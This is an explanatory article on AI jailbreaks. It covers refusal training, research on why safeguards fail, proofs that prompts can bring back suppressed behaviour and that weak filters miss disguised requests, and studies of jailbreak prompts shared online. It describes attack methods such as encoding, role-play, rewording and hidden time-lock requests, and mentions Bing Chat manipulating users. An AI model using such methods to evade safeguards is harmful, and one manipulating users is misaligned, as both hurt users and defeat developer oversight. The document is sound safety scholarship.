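# How malicious users learn to elicit harmful outputs from AI models, and the defences against it

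## How models are trained to refuse, and what a jailbreak is

A jailbreak is an input, or a way of writing inputs, that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models to refuse requests for help with weapons, malware and other serious harms. Users have looked for ways around that training since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, when the first jailbreaks began to spread on social media. Many of these users are researchers or hobbyists, but others want the harmful help itself. How easily they get it depends on how the model was trained to refuse.

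### From raw text to a model that declines

ChatGPT and its rivals run on foundation models, which are large neural networks that a developer trains on a large, varied dataset and then adapts to many uses. Most of the models relevant here are large language models, which write a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the software picks one. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the parameters of their best models private, so users can reach those models only through an app or a programming interface. Open-weight models have parameters that anyone can download, run and modify.

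Training begins with pretraining, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes as weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, during which the model learns from billions or trillions of examples. Nobody checks each thing the model learns, so along with chemistry, programming and medicine it picks up knowledge from those fields that could be used to hurt people. A model that has learned from virology papers, for instance, may give better help with dangerous biology. Developers can filter such material out, but much of it is dual use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, a vaccine laboratory needs much of the same information as someone planning an attack.

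Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on sample conversations that show the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's replies, and training makes replies like the highly rated ones more probable. Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. The sample conversations show the assistant refusing dangerous requests, and people give low ratings to replies that comply with such requests.

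Developers also practise red-teaming, which means trying to defeat safeguards in order to fix them, and they use the successful attacks in later rounds of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the result a "cat and mouse" game, because developers need a specific example of a failure before they can train against it. Too much of this training leads to more false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks by mistake.

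### Narrow jailbreaks, universal jailbreaks and prompt injection

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early formal definition. Given a prompt P that asks for something the model has learned to refuse, a jailbreak attack submits a modified prompt P′ instead. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to P. The attacker sees only the chat window and can choose P′ based on earlier replies. *Jailbroken* did not grade answers for accuracy, so an attack can count as successful even if the answer is wrong. Whether an answer would help a criminal depends on capability gain, which is how far a jailbroken model takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.

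Jailbreaks also differ in breadth. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak can be reused for a wide range of harmful requests in a domain, such as cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as typically low to moderate in severity and treats universal ones as the most concerning. Anthropic argues, both there and in a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, that serious harm often takes several steps, and someone with a narrow jailbreak may be stuck again at the next one. Anthropic had an interest in this distinction, because the US government had just restricted two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, over a jailbreak of Fable 5 that the company considered narrow. The argument is still sound, provided that no single step is dangerous enough by itself.

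People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the developer's safeguards, whereas in a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in text that the model will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email. Some job applicants, for example, have hidden white text on the white background of a CV to get a better rating from a recruiter's AI. Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data in a single stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. The distinction from jailbreaking is not always clear, because some writers also use "prompt injection" for users overriding a developer's instructions, and planted text can itself contain a jailbreak.

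### Two explanations from 2023

Wei and his co-authors proposed two reasons why refusal training fails, one of which they called competing objectives. Developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe. These aims usually agree, but a jailbreak sets them against each other, so that refusing would go against what the rest of the training rewards. For example, a quiz company might want its assistant to help players prepare without revealing tonight's answers. If a player asks for a thorough revision sheet on tonight's topic, a fuller sheet would be more helpful but might give away answers, and the wording of the request can affect how much the assistant includes.

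The other reason is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model has abilities in areas where it never practised refusing. Suppose the quiz company wrote all its training examples about secrecy in English, but the model also learned Welsh in pretraining. A player who asks in Welsh may get the answer, because the model's ability to answer carried over to Welsh but its habit of withholding didn't.

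To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues built attacks based on each principle and ran them, along with some popular jailbreaks from the internet, against OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red-teaming, which the models' training should have covered, and labelled the replies by hand. Without any attack, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 3% of the requests and Claude to none. For every request, at least one of the 28 attacks worked on each model. On another 317 requests that they had not looked at while designing the attacks, the best of three attacks succeeded for 96% on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

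The better evidence for these explanations comes from controls, because a high success rate alone doesn't show why an attack works. In one attack based on competing objectives, the researchers reversed the instructions that made refusal awkward but left the request unchanged, and the success rate on GPT-4 fell from 25% to zero. A comparison of models supported mismatched generalisation. An attack that used a certain text encoding failed on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly could not read the encoded requests. GPT-4 could read them and answered about a third, so its greater capability had made it vulnerable in a new way.

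This is why the paper argues that larger models will not solve the problem by themselves. Competing objectives come from what the training optimises. The published method for training GPT-4's predecessors rewards good replies but also penalises drift from the base model, so safety trades off against pretraining even during safety training. Patching individual attacks is not enough either. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained against them, and it even refused a harmless request framed as role-play, but other methods worked on it. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need "safety-capability parity", meaning they must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter cannot block an encoded request that it cannot decode. They could not inspect the training of either company's model, and acknowledged that their confirmation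 was indirect.

### The first few words

A year later, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training acts mostly on the opening of a reply. Given 330 harmful instructions, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with one of two stock refusals. The base version of the same model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its replies with a few words of refusal, that rate dropped to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining seldom go on to comply.

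A little arithmetic shows why this is a weakness. The probability of a harmful reply is a product:

P(whole reply) = P(first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

If training reduces the probability of starting a harmful answer to zero, the probability of the whole answer is also zero, even if the model would almost certainly continue one it had started. The model then passes its tests, but it remains vulnerable to anything that gets it past the opening. Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that trained and base models assign to the tokens of harmful answers and found that the large differences were in the first few tokens. When given just the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the trained Llama model went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases.

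This is an unintended result of training. People who write sample refusals do not write replies that start to comply and then stop, so the model sees no examples of recovery. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the feedback has nothing further to correct. To fill the gap, the researchers trained the Llama model on 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal, mixed with ordinary material. The 42.1% figure fell to 2.8%, with a small loss in general quality. The improvement was smaller against attacks found by automated search, from 65.6% to 19.0% on one benchmark. Depth clearly helps, but it did not make even this small model robust.

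### What later research has confirmed and changed

Those figures describe models that few people would choose today. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many leading models now resist most older methods, but attackers keep finding new ones. One public effort collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

The explanations proposed in 2023 have outlasted the models of that time. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats them as the prominent hypothesis, but adds that the specific reasons for failure remain poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually. This fits the 2023 results, in which combined attacks were also the strongest. However, such attacks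 do not test mismatched generalisation in isolation, because a combination can also set a model's objectives against each other.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested whether reasoning remedies shallow safety in four open-weight models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which ought to give them room to reconsider. But switching the reasoning on did not make any of the four better at refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones at the same time. The models also tended to decide early whether to refuse. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning, whether it would eventually refuse. The classifier scored between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When they cut the reasoning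 off after its first fifth and had the model answer repeatedly from there, the answers nearly always agreed with one another. They grant that an early decision is not a fault when a request is plainly harmful or plainly harmless.

Shallowness results from how developers train models, however, and they can reduce it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training order that suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total, with most of the gain persisting between the 20th and 100th tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the request before committing to a response, which moves the effect of training away from the opening words. Concentration inside the network is also a concern. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) gathers findings that a few components are responsible for most of the refusal behaviour, including a study that traced it to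 50 attention heads (units that relate one part of a text to another) in Llama models.

All this work concerns refusal. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead studied how a model produces a harmful answer once it no longer refuses. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken versions of three open-weight models and estimated how much each parameter contributed to them. They then set the most important parameters to zero, sparing any that ordinary tasks also needed. Removing about 0.0005 to 0.001% of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful output under jailbreaks. This held even with refusal disabled, when the models often produced gibberish instead. General abilities mostly survived, though the models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless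 requests. Removing parameters identified from malware answers alone also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harmful output rely on shared parameters.

The study found that this machinery was easier to separate from everything else in models with alignment training than in base models, which suggests that safety training is more than a veneer. In OLMo 3, a model with saved versions from successive stages of training, a separation that did not depend on refusal appeared only after developers had trained it to prefer good replies over bad ones. The altered models kept the underlying knowledge. They could still recognise a harmful request and explain the danger, and fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored their ability to answer it. Orgad and colleagues describe refusal as a gate in front of capabilities that remain, and offer their method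 as a way to understand models, not yet as a defence to deploy.

### Layers of defence

Refusal training leaves much of a model's dangerous capability intact, so developers add other safeguards. They filter dangerous material out of the training data and reserve some models or functions for vetted users. They also run safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read inputs or outputs and block those they judge dangerous. Developers use cross-session monitoring to look for signs of probing or misuse across many requests, conversations or accounts, and account enforcement to warn, restrict or ban the users responsible. This layering is called defence in depth, and it means an attacker must defeat several imperfect safeguards instead of one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argues for this approach on the grounds that every safeguard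 in the industry is vulnerable to some jailbreak. It says the company therefore tries to keep jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch quickly the ones that work.

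## A proof that prompts can bring back suppressed behaviour

Refusal training makes harmful answers rare but leaves the model able to write them. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that if a model meets certain conditions and has even a tiny chance of behaving badly, some prompt, not necessarily a long one, will bring that behaviour out.

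### The model as a mixture of two writers

The proof treats a model's output as the work of two imaginary writers, one who behaves well and one who behaves badly. The probability that the model gives to any piece of text is

P(text) = α × P₋(text) + (1 − α) × P₊(text)

where P₋ is the badly behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone has typed a prompt. Safety training makes α small.

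The text so far affects which of the two writers the model imitates. Suppose two people answer letters at a shop's complaints desk, one courteous and one rude, and you are reading an unsigned reply. You would start by betting on the courteous one, who writes nearly all the letters. Each rude sentence makes the other more likely, and after enough of them you would expect the next sentence to be rude as well. A prompt shifts the model's predictions in the same way. If each sentence favours the bad component by β nats, then after n sentences

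odds of the bad component = α/(1 − α) × e^(βn)

A nat is a unit of evidence based on natural logarithms. One nat multiplies the odds by e, which is about 2.7.

The odds are even when the prompt has about ln(1/α)/β sentences. If β is 1 and α is one in a million, that is about 14 sentences, because the natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8. If α is one in a trillion, it is about 28. Suppressing the behaviour a million times more strongly therefore only doubles the length of the prompt needed.

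| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the bad component, α = one in a million | Weight of the bad component, α = one in a million million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0000000001% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 0.000002% |
| 14 | 55% | 0.0001% |
| 18 | 98.5% | 0.007% |
| 28 | over 99.99% | 59% |
| 32 | over 99.99% | 98.7% |

After 14 sentences, the more heavily trained model is roughly where the less heavily trained one started. The change is also abrupt, since the bad component in that second model goes from 2% to 98% within eight sentences.

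This arithmetic assumes that a suitable prompt exists. Wolf and colleagues show that one does by sampling prompts from the bad component. They assume that the two components are "distinguishable", meaning that each new sentence sampled from the bad component favours that component over the good one by more than β nats on average, however long the text already is. A prompt of n sentences then favours the bad component by more than βn nats on average, so at least one prompt must favour it by more than βn nats.

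The full theorem adds a measure of behaviour. Every sentence gets a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some trait, such as politeness, and the bad component's average score stays at or below a negative number γ whatever the prompt. A prompt of length

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

is then enough to bring the whole model's average score below γ + ε. With β = 1, α at one in a million and ε = 0.1, that makes 18 sentences.

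The theorem guarantees only that a prompt can make the model behave about as badly as its bad component. If that component gives a harmful answer half the time, so will the prompted model. One reader overstated the result in the comments on *Jailbreaking is empirical evidence for inner misalignment*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, claiming that a prompt can make any possible behaviour as close to certain as an attacker likes. The reader withdrew the claim after rereading the proof. The theorem also has no bearing on capability gain, because its score measures how bad a sentence is, not whether it is correct.

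### What happened with a real model

Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a stand-in, a copy of Meta's Llama 2 13B chat that they fine-tuned to be disagreeable. They then gave the ordinary chat model prompts that the bad copy had written, and the ordinary model's predictions converged on those of the bad copy. A curve fitted to the first few sentences gave an estimate of about three sentences for ln(1/α)/β, the length needed for even odds, and the model's behaviour changed at around that length. Adding an instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

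Comparing the two models directly gave a β of about 20, so each sentence multiplied the odds by several hundred million. When the researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 2 without its safety training, β was about five times smaller. They conjecture that training from human feedback makes bad behaviour less likely but also easier to single out, which would undo some of the benefit. They tested only two traits, agreeableness and opposition to immigration, and leave the conjecture as an open question.

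A single sentence can display either trait, because both are attitudes. Help with a weapon would take many correct sentences in a row, and the theorem covers only the next sentence. Wolf and colleagues note that the same mathematics works if the unit is a paragraph instead of a sentence, but α and β would then have different values, which nobody has measured.

### How well the assumptions hold

Anyone can split a probability distribution into two parts on paper, so treating a model as a mixture assumes little. The proof's relevance to real models depends on whether prompts shift them between those parts as the formula predicts. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested this on small models trained on artificial text from five known sources. They fine-tuned the models to favour one source, then tried to bring back the others by putting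 examples in the prompt. Light fine-tuning changed how likely the models were to use each source far more than it changed what they had learned about it. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, safety training likewise lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour but did not stop examples from restoring it.

The mixture picture predicts this, but that doesn't prove it right. Formulas with no such theory behind them fitted the complete curves from the small models about as well as Arora and colleagues' formula did, but theirs was better at predicting the rest of each curve from its first 5%.

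The assumption that every sentence adds the same amount of evidence is probably too strong. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters up to 128 examples of someone answering questions in character, for instance as a psychopath or a narcissist. The evidence grew as the number of examples raised to a power below one, so each example added less than the one before. For Llama 3.1 8B, their formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with behaviour they had not used to fit it.

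The defender benefits a little if each added sentence provides less evidence than the last. If total evidence grew with the square root of the prompt's length, the 14 and 28 sentences in the worked example would become about 190 and 760. Making the behaviour a million times rarer would then quadruple the prompt's length instead of doubling it, which is still a small gain for so much more suppression. Wolf and colleagues cover this case in an appendix and show that the theorem still holds, with a different formula for the prompt's length.

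Bigelow and colleagues also found that behaviour switched suddenly near even odds, so a tester who stops just short of that point may see little of the suppressed behaviour. In the same experiments, they altered the model's internal state directly, a technique called activation steering, which shifted the odds by a roughly constant amount whatever the prompt. A developer could use steering to move the switching point further away, though very strong steering had unpredictable effects.

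The theorem also assumes that a prompt can be as long as necessary, but every real model has a maximum prompt length. Wolf and colleagues mention that such a limit could in theory protect a well-aligned model. This would be hard to achieve in practice, because to withstand a prompt of 1,000 sentences at β = 1, training would have to push α below e^(−1000), or about one in 10^434, and leading models accept prompts as long as a book. The theorem stops applying only when α is exactly zero, which is one reason some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge instead of suppressing it.

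Refusals during a conversation make an attack harder. When a user directly asks for something harmful and the model declines, the refusal becomes part of the text, and the user has to outweigh the evidence it adds for the good component. On the estimates for Llama 2, that takes about one and a half sentences of attack for every sentence the model has written, plus a margin. A developer's standing instructions at the start of a conversation work the same way, so longer instructions require a proportionally longer attack. Generating many answers and keeping the best-behaved one helps much less, because the length of the attack needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. At β = 1, choosing from a thousand answers adds seven sentences to the attack.

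This does not settle how hard a working prompt is to find. Another reader of the LessWrong essay objected that encryption also has "adversarial inputs", the correct passwords, and is secure because they are too hard to find. The comparison is useful, but a password is one string among an astronomical number of wrong ones, while Wolf and colleagues proved that a long enough prompt from the bad component will probably work. Their estimates for Llama 2 imply that about five sentences would succeed nine times in ten. The attacker still needs a source of text that resembles the bad component. The researchers got theirs by fine-tuning a model whose parameters they had. People attacking a private model don't have its parameters and must find a substitute source, which takes effort and may leave traces in the developer's logs.

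### Why a weaker filter cannot catch everything

Wolf and colleagues' theorem involves only a user and a model, but many services put a safety classifier between them. The prompts in the proof should be easy for a classifier to spot, because they work by resembling examples of bad behaviour. But an attacker could disguise a prompt, and a filter that uses little compute has a limited ability to detect disguised prompts.

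*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof relies on the filter having less computing power than the model. Companies like filters because they are much cheaper than retraining a model, and filters stay cheap by being smaller and faster than the models they guard, according to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025).

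It relies on time-lock puzzles, which are messages that anyone can open but only after a set amount of computing. The classic version, from 1996, takes a number r and a number n that is the product of two large secret primes, and asks for

r^(2^t) mod n

that is, the remainder after squaring r over and over, t times, and dividing by n. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can use them to take a shortcut. As far as anyone knows, everyone else must do all t squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. With t at a billion, the maker needs a few thousand steps and everyone else needs a billion.

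In the proof, an ordinary-looking prompt hides a locked request in word choices that would otherwise be random. The model has enough time to unlock the request, but the filter doesn't. Because the filter can't distinguish these word choices from random ones, it must either let the prompt through or block innocent prompts that look the same. This works for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts.

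The result assumes that time-lock puzzles and one-way functions exist, which cryptographers generally accept but have not proved. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and here they make the puzzle look random. The result also assumes that the filter is substantially weaker than the model and cannot look inside it, though the filter's makers may train it by querying the model as often as they like. Ball and colleagues give another version that needs only one-way functions and defeats even filters more powerful than the model, but it requires the model and the attacker to share a secret key, which seems unlikely to happen by accident.

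An obvious objection is that the model in the main proof is contrived, because it looks for hidden puzzles and obeys whatever it finds inside. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), the published version of the work, the researchers reply that a filter imposed from outside has to work for every model, so one model that defeats it is enough. They had also pointed to a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which thieves stole more than $60 million using a flaw that experts had thought purely theoretical. The first reply correctly rules out a guarantee that covers every model, but experiments are needed to show whether prompts of this kind exist for any model on the market.

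Ball and colleagues tested two small filters with 1,097 known jailbreaks. Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter filter from Meta, let 34% of them through, and Google's 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma let 79% through. When the researchers encoded the same prompts, those rates rose to as much as 88% and 92%, depending on the encoding. Because both filters are small, the figures are a poor guide to what a leading company's own filters would miss. They do show that an attacker can exploit a weak filter without anything as elaborate as a time-lock puzzle. Quanta Magazine describes later work in which encoded requests also got past the filters of Google's Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Wei and colleagues had warned about this in 2023, when they called for safeguards as sophisticated as the model.

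Ball and colleagues proved that filtering the model's answers can also fail, even when the filter is more powerful than the model, but only where neither the model nor the filter can determine in advance whether an answer is harmful. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. They accept that where harm is easy to recognise, a filter on answers is easy to build. Plain instructions for making a bomb are much closer to that case, so the theorem is no reason to stop checking what a model writes.

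A developer could get around the limit on filtering prompts in two ways. The first is to run a filter about as powerful as the model, which is expensive and raises the question of how to align the filter. The second is to have the safeguard read the model's internal workings as well as its inputs and outputs. Ball and colleagues favour the second and want government auditors to have access to the internals too. Tests, such as those of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, are needed to measure how often a filter fails in practice.

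### What known triggers do to a claim of alignment

A model with known jailbreaks can still count as "aligned" under some definitions. Wolf and colleagues measure alignment as average behaviour without an adversarial prompt, so a model can score close to +1 while a jailbreak for it circulates online. Little changes for most people, who will never type the jailbreak, but one working jailbreak is enough to disprove any claim by the developer that the model behaves well on every input.

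The difference between these two meanings grows once a trigger is public. Behaviour that appears once in a million ordinary conversations may be the normal response for a person who has copied the right text, so a model's rate of misbehaviour on ordinary prompts doesn't predict how it will respond to someone who chooses the prompt. The useful questions for a company running a service are therefore how much effort it takes to find a working trigger and how soon the company will notice it, which are also the questions behind defence in depth.

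Many people also use "aligned" to mean that the model has taken on the values its developers tried to teach it. People have long disputed whether jailbreaks are evidence that a model hasn't done so.

### Is a jailbreak an alignment failure?

*Jailbreaking is empirical evidence for inner misalignment* uses "inner misalignment" to mean that training rewarded the right behaviour but the model learned something else that earned the same rewards. The essay considers only clearly harmful requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe. It points out that no one who rated answers during training marked those recipes as good, and that companies have every incentive to stop them. The model can also recognise that the request is harmful. If it still complies when somebody changes the language or format, the essay argues, then it learned narrower habits that gave the right answers in training rather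 than the simple rule against helping people cause serious harm.

This is an argument against "alignment by default", the view that capable models will pick up human values easily because their training text is full of them. A rule against helping with obvious atrocities should be about the easiest value to learn. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from philosophy. It argues that fine-tuning gives a model dispositions that work in familiar cases, but not the ability to deliberate when its aims conflict. This leaves the model open to attacks that exploit the competing objectives Wei and colleagues described. The paper compares such a model to a person who follows moral rules of thumb and gets unusual cases wrong.

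One reply is that being fooled is different from having bad values. In the novel *Ender's Game*, a boy destroys a planet because adults have convinced him that he is playing a simulation. Some jailbreaks similarly give the model a false story in which helping would be right, and the model cannot check it. A reader of the LessWrong essay concludes that such a model is gullible but has decent values. That seems right for those jailbreaks, but it does not cover the ones that only reword or reformat a request, because they offer no false reason to comply.

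The same reader's second reply is that a language model can imitate many characters, and some jailbreaks replace the helpful assistant with another character while leaving the assistant's values intact. This fits the mixture picture well. The essay's author responds that what matters is whether the whole model is safe. For anyone worried about harm, this is the better point, because the assistant's good values don't protect a victim when another character is answering.

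For plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks are good evidence that models learned something narrower than their developers intended. They are much weaker evidence that a model has harmful goals of its own, because a jailbroken model is still carrying out the wishes of a person who supplied the bad intention. People were already making this distinction when Microsoft's Bing Chat became notorious for manipulating its users. Commenters on another LessWrong post, *Stop posting prompt injections on Twitter and calling it "misalignment"*, considered that behaviour closer to an alignment failure than a user tricking a model into saying a racist word, since nobody had crafted a prompt to produce the manipulation.

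Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that much misuse needs no jailbreak, because the model lacks the information that would show a request is harmful. A phishing email, for example, may be an ordinary message about a deadline with a link to click. The harm is in the linked page, which the model does not have access to, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary emails too. Someone working on a biological weapon would likewise ask mostly ordinary questions about biology. Making the model stricter would produce more false positives and still miss much of the misuse.

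They conclude that the main defences belong outside the model, for instance in email scanners that catch phishing whoever wrote it. They also favour looking for misuse after the fact, since hundreds of requests from one account provide far more evidence about its owner than any single request does. Safety engineers in other fields already take a similar approach. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) note that engineers traditionally assess a system where people will use it, so they consider roads and weather when assessing a self-driving car's safety, whereas people working on leading AI models tend to consider the model apart from any particular use.

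The best answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the missing context doesn't always matter. A model should refuse to give out a nerve agent recipe no matter who asks. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a response to their essay, argues that some protections work best in the model and others around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor accept more of this than their title suggests. They make exceptions for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children, and they don't consider red-teaming or alignment useless. They also call jailbreaks "potentially fixable", which is optimistic given Wolf and colleagues' theorem. But their best reply holds even if they are wrong about that, because people could still use a model to write phishing emails if every jailbreak were fixed.

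The two sides are therefore mostly talking about different requests. A jailbreak shows that training fell short when the harm is plain from the text, but a model with excellent values could still help a criminal when the harm depends on what the user does next. *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research at OpenAI, proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. The distinction is useful in practice, though, because reducing one risk can increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a future AI that reliably pursues its users' goals will also do so for users with terrible goals. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle, and that in the meantime robustness, methods for controlling AI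 systems and especially good governance are essential.

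## Jailbreak prompts shared online and sold as a service

Wolf and colleagues proved that working jailbreak prompts exist, but someone still has to find them, and that person need not be the one who uses them. Since ChatGPT's first months, people have posted the jailbreaks they found for others to copy, and some later allegedly built a business on getting strangers past a model's safeguards.

### What users shared in 2023

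*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the jailbreaks that ordinary users share. The researchers collected prompts from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified jailbreaks mainly by the labels users had given their own posts, and checked much of the material by hand. Of 15,140 prompts, 1,405 were jailbreaks. The true number in circulation was certainly higher, because the researchers chose places popular with ChatGPT users and could not see what people exchanged in private.

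The jailbreaks came from only 803 accounts, and 632 of those posted just one, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign that most contributors were amateurs. Another 28 accounts posted jailbreaks over more than 100 days and shared nine each on average. The most prolific, a Discord user, refined and posted 36 over 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models. The audience was much larger. One Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaks had about 13,500 members, while only 183 accounts had posted the jailbreaks that the researchers found there, though nobody knows how many of the other members copied one.

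A new jailbreak usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the prompt-sharing websites 23 days later on average. From September 2023 the websites were the main source, contributing over three quarters of the jailbreaks in the following months. Some users there had begun to package a prompt with a model, so visitors did not have to copy the prompt themselves. One group of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because the people sharing it feared detection and had asked each other not to post it publicly.

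The researchers sorted the jailbreak prompts into 131 families with similar wording. About nine in ten families were small, shared by two accounts over 42 days on average. The 11 largest involved 24 accounts on average and circulated for 208 days. One of the most effective prompts had been online for more than 240 days.

### How well the prompts worked, and for how long

Shen and colleagues then took five prompts from each of the 11 largest families and combined them with 390 questions that OpenAI's rules forbade its models to answer. They tried each combination five times on each of six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. They counted an attempt as successful if the model answered the question instead of refusing or describing the subject in general terms.

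GPT-3.5 answered an average of 68.5% of the forbidden questions with a jailbreak, but it also answered 41% without one, because the forbidden topics included some it often answered freely, such as political campaigning and legal and financial advice. The questions about illegal activity are a better test. GPT-3.5 answered 5.3% of these when asked plainly, 51.7% with an average jailbreak and all of them with the best one. For GPT-4 the figures were 1.3%, 54.4% and 100%. Someone who picked a well-known prompt at random therefore had about an even chance of getting an answer, and could improve those odds by reading the comments, where users discussed which prompts worked.

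People copying a prompt did not need to match it to the right model. On the one website that recorded the intended target, users had written about 90% of the jailbreaks for GPT-3.5, but the best of the tested prompts also succeeded 91% of the time on PaLM 2 and 97% on ChatGLM, a Chinese open-weight model. Popularity was not much of a guide to quality either, since a sample of 129 prompts from the smaller families succeeded on GPT-3.5 almost as often as the famous ones.

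The researchers repeated the test on three successive versions of GPT-3.5:

| Version (2023) | No jailbreak | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Small families, average | Small families, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

By November, GPT-3.5 was less likely to answer a question if a famous jailbreak was added to it. The model refused even to add one and one when the question came with one of the disabled prompts. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. The change seems to have blocked the jailbreak prompts rather than harmful questions, since plain questions succeeded as often as before. Automatic rewording raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to as much as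 85.7%, and three prompts from small families still succeeded more than 80% of the time without rewording.

They also tested three separate filters on the March version. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks a model's answers, lowered the success rate of the best prompts by 43 percentage points, but lowered the average success rate across all prompts by only 9. The other two filters lowered the average by 3 points or less.

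Developers have since replaced all six models, so these percentages don't show how a model released in 2026 would respond. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes resistance to older methods, so a prompt from 2023 will probably fail on a leading model today, but one posted last week may work. Weaker safeguards, such as the small filters that Ball and colleagues tested, still miss many known jailbreaks.

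### Published jailbreaks as training data

Developers can train their models against jailbreaks that are shared publicly. Shen and colleagues released their collection partly to help developers, and planned to update it twice a year.

There is only indirect evidence that developers have trained models on published jailbreak prompts. Claude v1.3 resisted role-play attacks, which Wei and colleagues attributed to its training. GPT-3.5's refusal to do a simple sum may be further evidence, although a separate filter that recognised the prompts would have had the same effect. The researchers could not see the companies' training data, so they could not tell whether it included any particular published prompt.

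Published jailbreaks have probably also entered training data by accident, since developers pretrain their models on huge amounts of web text and many of these prompts were on public pages. The effect is hard to predict. A model might learn to recognise jailbreaks from discussions of them, but it might equally learn from posts in which users show off their successes that chatbots comply with such prompts. To find out, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with and without those pages.

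### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

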